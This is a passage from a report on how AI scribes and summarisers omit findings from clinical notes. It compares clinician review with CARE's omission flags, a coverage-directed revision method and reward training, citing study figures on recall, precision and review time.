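Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, each reviewed 25 documents from the visit conversations and the public hospital records. They read the source and the AI summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary. They saw CARE's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

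| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| True omissions found by the clinician or CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| True omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% overstates how much the flags helped clinicians, because it counts an omission as found whenever CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights are a better measure. All three highlighted more omissions with flags than without, but the overall gain of about ten points could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

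The share of omissions highlighted varied more between clinicians than between reviews with and without flags. Without flags, one clinician highlighted 70% of the omissions and another highlighted 20%. With flags, the second clinician highlighted 33%. Clinicians also found omissions that CARE had not flagged, which made up 22.3% of the total, so the flags should not replace reading the record.

It is not clear that the flags improved the final summaries. When GPT-5 relabeled 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate was about 12 percentage points lower than before editing, with or without flags. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would leave little for the flags to improve. By GPT-5's labels, only 17.7% of the flags pointed to a true omission, slightly more than the 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights that did.

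The result for time may not apply to the current version of CARE, because the study used an earlier one, which flagged about 25 sentences per review and caught 56.7% of the omissions. At the rates in the main tests, a similar mix of documents would produce about 47 flags per review. Clinicians would be shown more of the omissions, but they would also have nearly twice as many flags to check.

### How many omissions physicians catch unaided

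The clinicians in that study had the source in front of them and were looking for omissions. A doctor signing a note after a busy clinic probably catches fewer. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave physicians notes with planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

Unlike automated judges, physicians were not notably worse at catching omissions than other errors, but they still missed at least two-thirds of both. About one in six notes from commercial scribes has an important omission. If physicians caught these at the same rate, roughly one in nine signed notes would still have one. This estimate is rough because real omissions may be harder or easier to notice than planted ones.

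Routine review may also be less careful than review in an experiment. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes training standards for junior doctors who use AI scribes, points out that review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens. It finds that the published evidence addresses neither condition. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a warning from Australia's health care safety commission that clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output as accurate and complete. Doctors have less reason to check a scribe that is usually right, so as omissions become rarer in drafts, each one could become more likely to get past review.

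### Having a model add what is missing

Software can also revise the draft before the clinician sees it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called Coverage-Directed Revision. A language model first turns the transcript into a knowledge graph, a network of concepts such as symptoms and drugs, each linked to the places in the conversation where it came up. The method uses the concepts but not the relations between them.

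Next, a model lists the concepts in the draft note. A program marks a concept from the graph as missing if its name does not appear in the draft and nothing on the draft's list is close to it in meaning. The revising model then receives each missing concept with up to two passages that mention it, and must add a short sentence about the concept if the passages support one. For the kidney stone patient, it might receive "lung nodule" with the doctor's remark about it.

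Hossain and colleagues tested the method on 45 rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated medical visits, with drafts from four models. They measured recall against the clinician's note. Recall rose in every test, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points for the rehabilitation sessions and 2.0 to 5.8 points for the visits. When GPT-5 Pro wrote and revised the rehabilitation notes, recall rose from 43.4% to 46.6%.

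These figures are low partly because the recordings did not support about half of what the therapists wrote. For example, a therapist sees how a patient walks but may never describe it aloud. Among claims the transcript did support, recall for Qwen2.5-72B's drafts rose from 50.4% to 60.1%.

Naming the missing concepts seems to help, much as checking particular facts helped automated judges. Hossain and colleagues repeated the revision with the same instruction to add content, but supplied the full transcript instead of the list of missing concepts. Revising with the list recovered about 5% more of the therapists' concepts.

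Revision also made the notes longer and less reliable. Across three of the models, it added 4,703 claims to the rehabilitation notes, and a checker found support in the transcript for 75.0% of them. Each note gained about 35 claims, about nine of them unsupported, while recovering roughly one claim that the therapist had considered worth recording. The checker may have been wrong about some of the nine. Precision measured against the therapists' notes fell from 26.3% to 22.0%, though this mostly reflects how short those notes were.

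This looks like a poor tradeoff for critical findings, at least without a filter for importance. The method adds whatever the graph contains, and the graphs captured only 8% to 15% of the medical concepts in the therapists' notes, so it could easily miss an important finding. A doctor would also have to check all the new sentences for errors. CARE's false alarms waste the doctor's time, but they don't add anything untrue to the record.

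### Review compared with a better reward

A training reward can reduce only the kinds of omission that its fact list or checklist covers, and only in models that a developer can train. Clinician review works even on a product the hospital cannot change. It can also catch a finding that no checklist covers, because the clinician reads the patient's own record. But review takes a clinician's time for every summary, while a developer does the work of improving a reward once, during training.

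The available figures suggest that reward training and flagging have benefits of similar size. In the study by Jhaveri and colleagues, training on claim F1 reduced the share of missing facts by about an eighth. In the CARE study, flags lowered the share of omissions that clinicians failed to highlight from 49.6% to 39.7%, a reduction of about a fifth, though the true effect could be much smaller. The studies measured different things, and neither tracked critical findings separately. The gains should largely add up, since a reward reduces omissions in the draft and flags help the clinician find those that remain.

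The length of the record probably matters more than the choice between them. Checking two flagged sentences in a radiology report takes so little time that skipping it would be hard to justify. For a long hospital stay, however, CARE flags most of the record. The clinicians in the study took about eight seconds to read and edit per source sentence, and at that pace 236 flagged sentences would take half an hour. Few doctors have that long for one discharge summary, so for these patients the draft itself has to be more complete, or the software has to flag only critical findings. A shorter list would work for the nodule, provided that the model grading importance recognizes it as critical.
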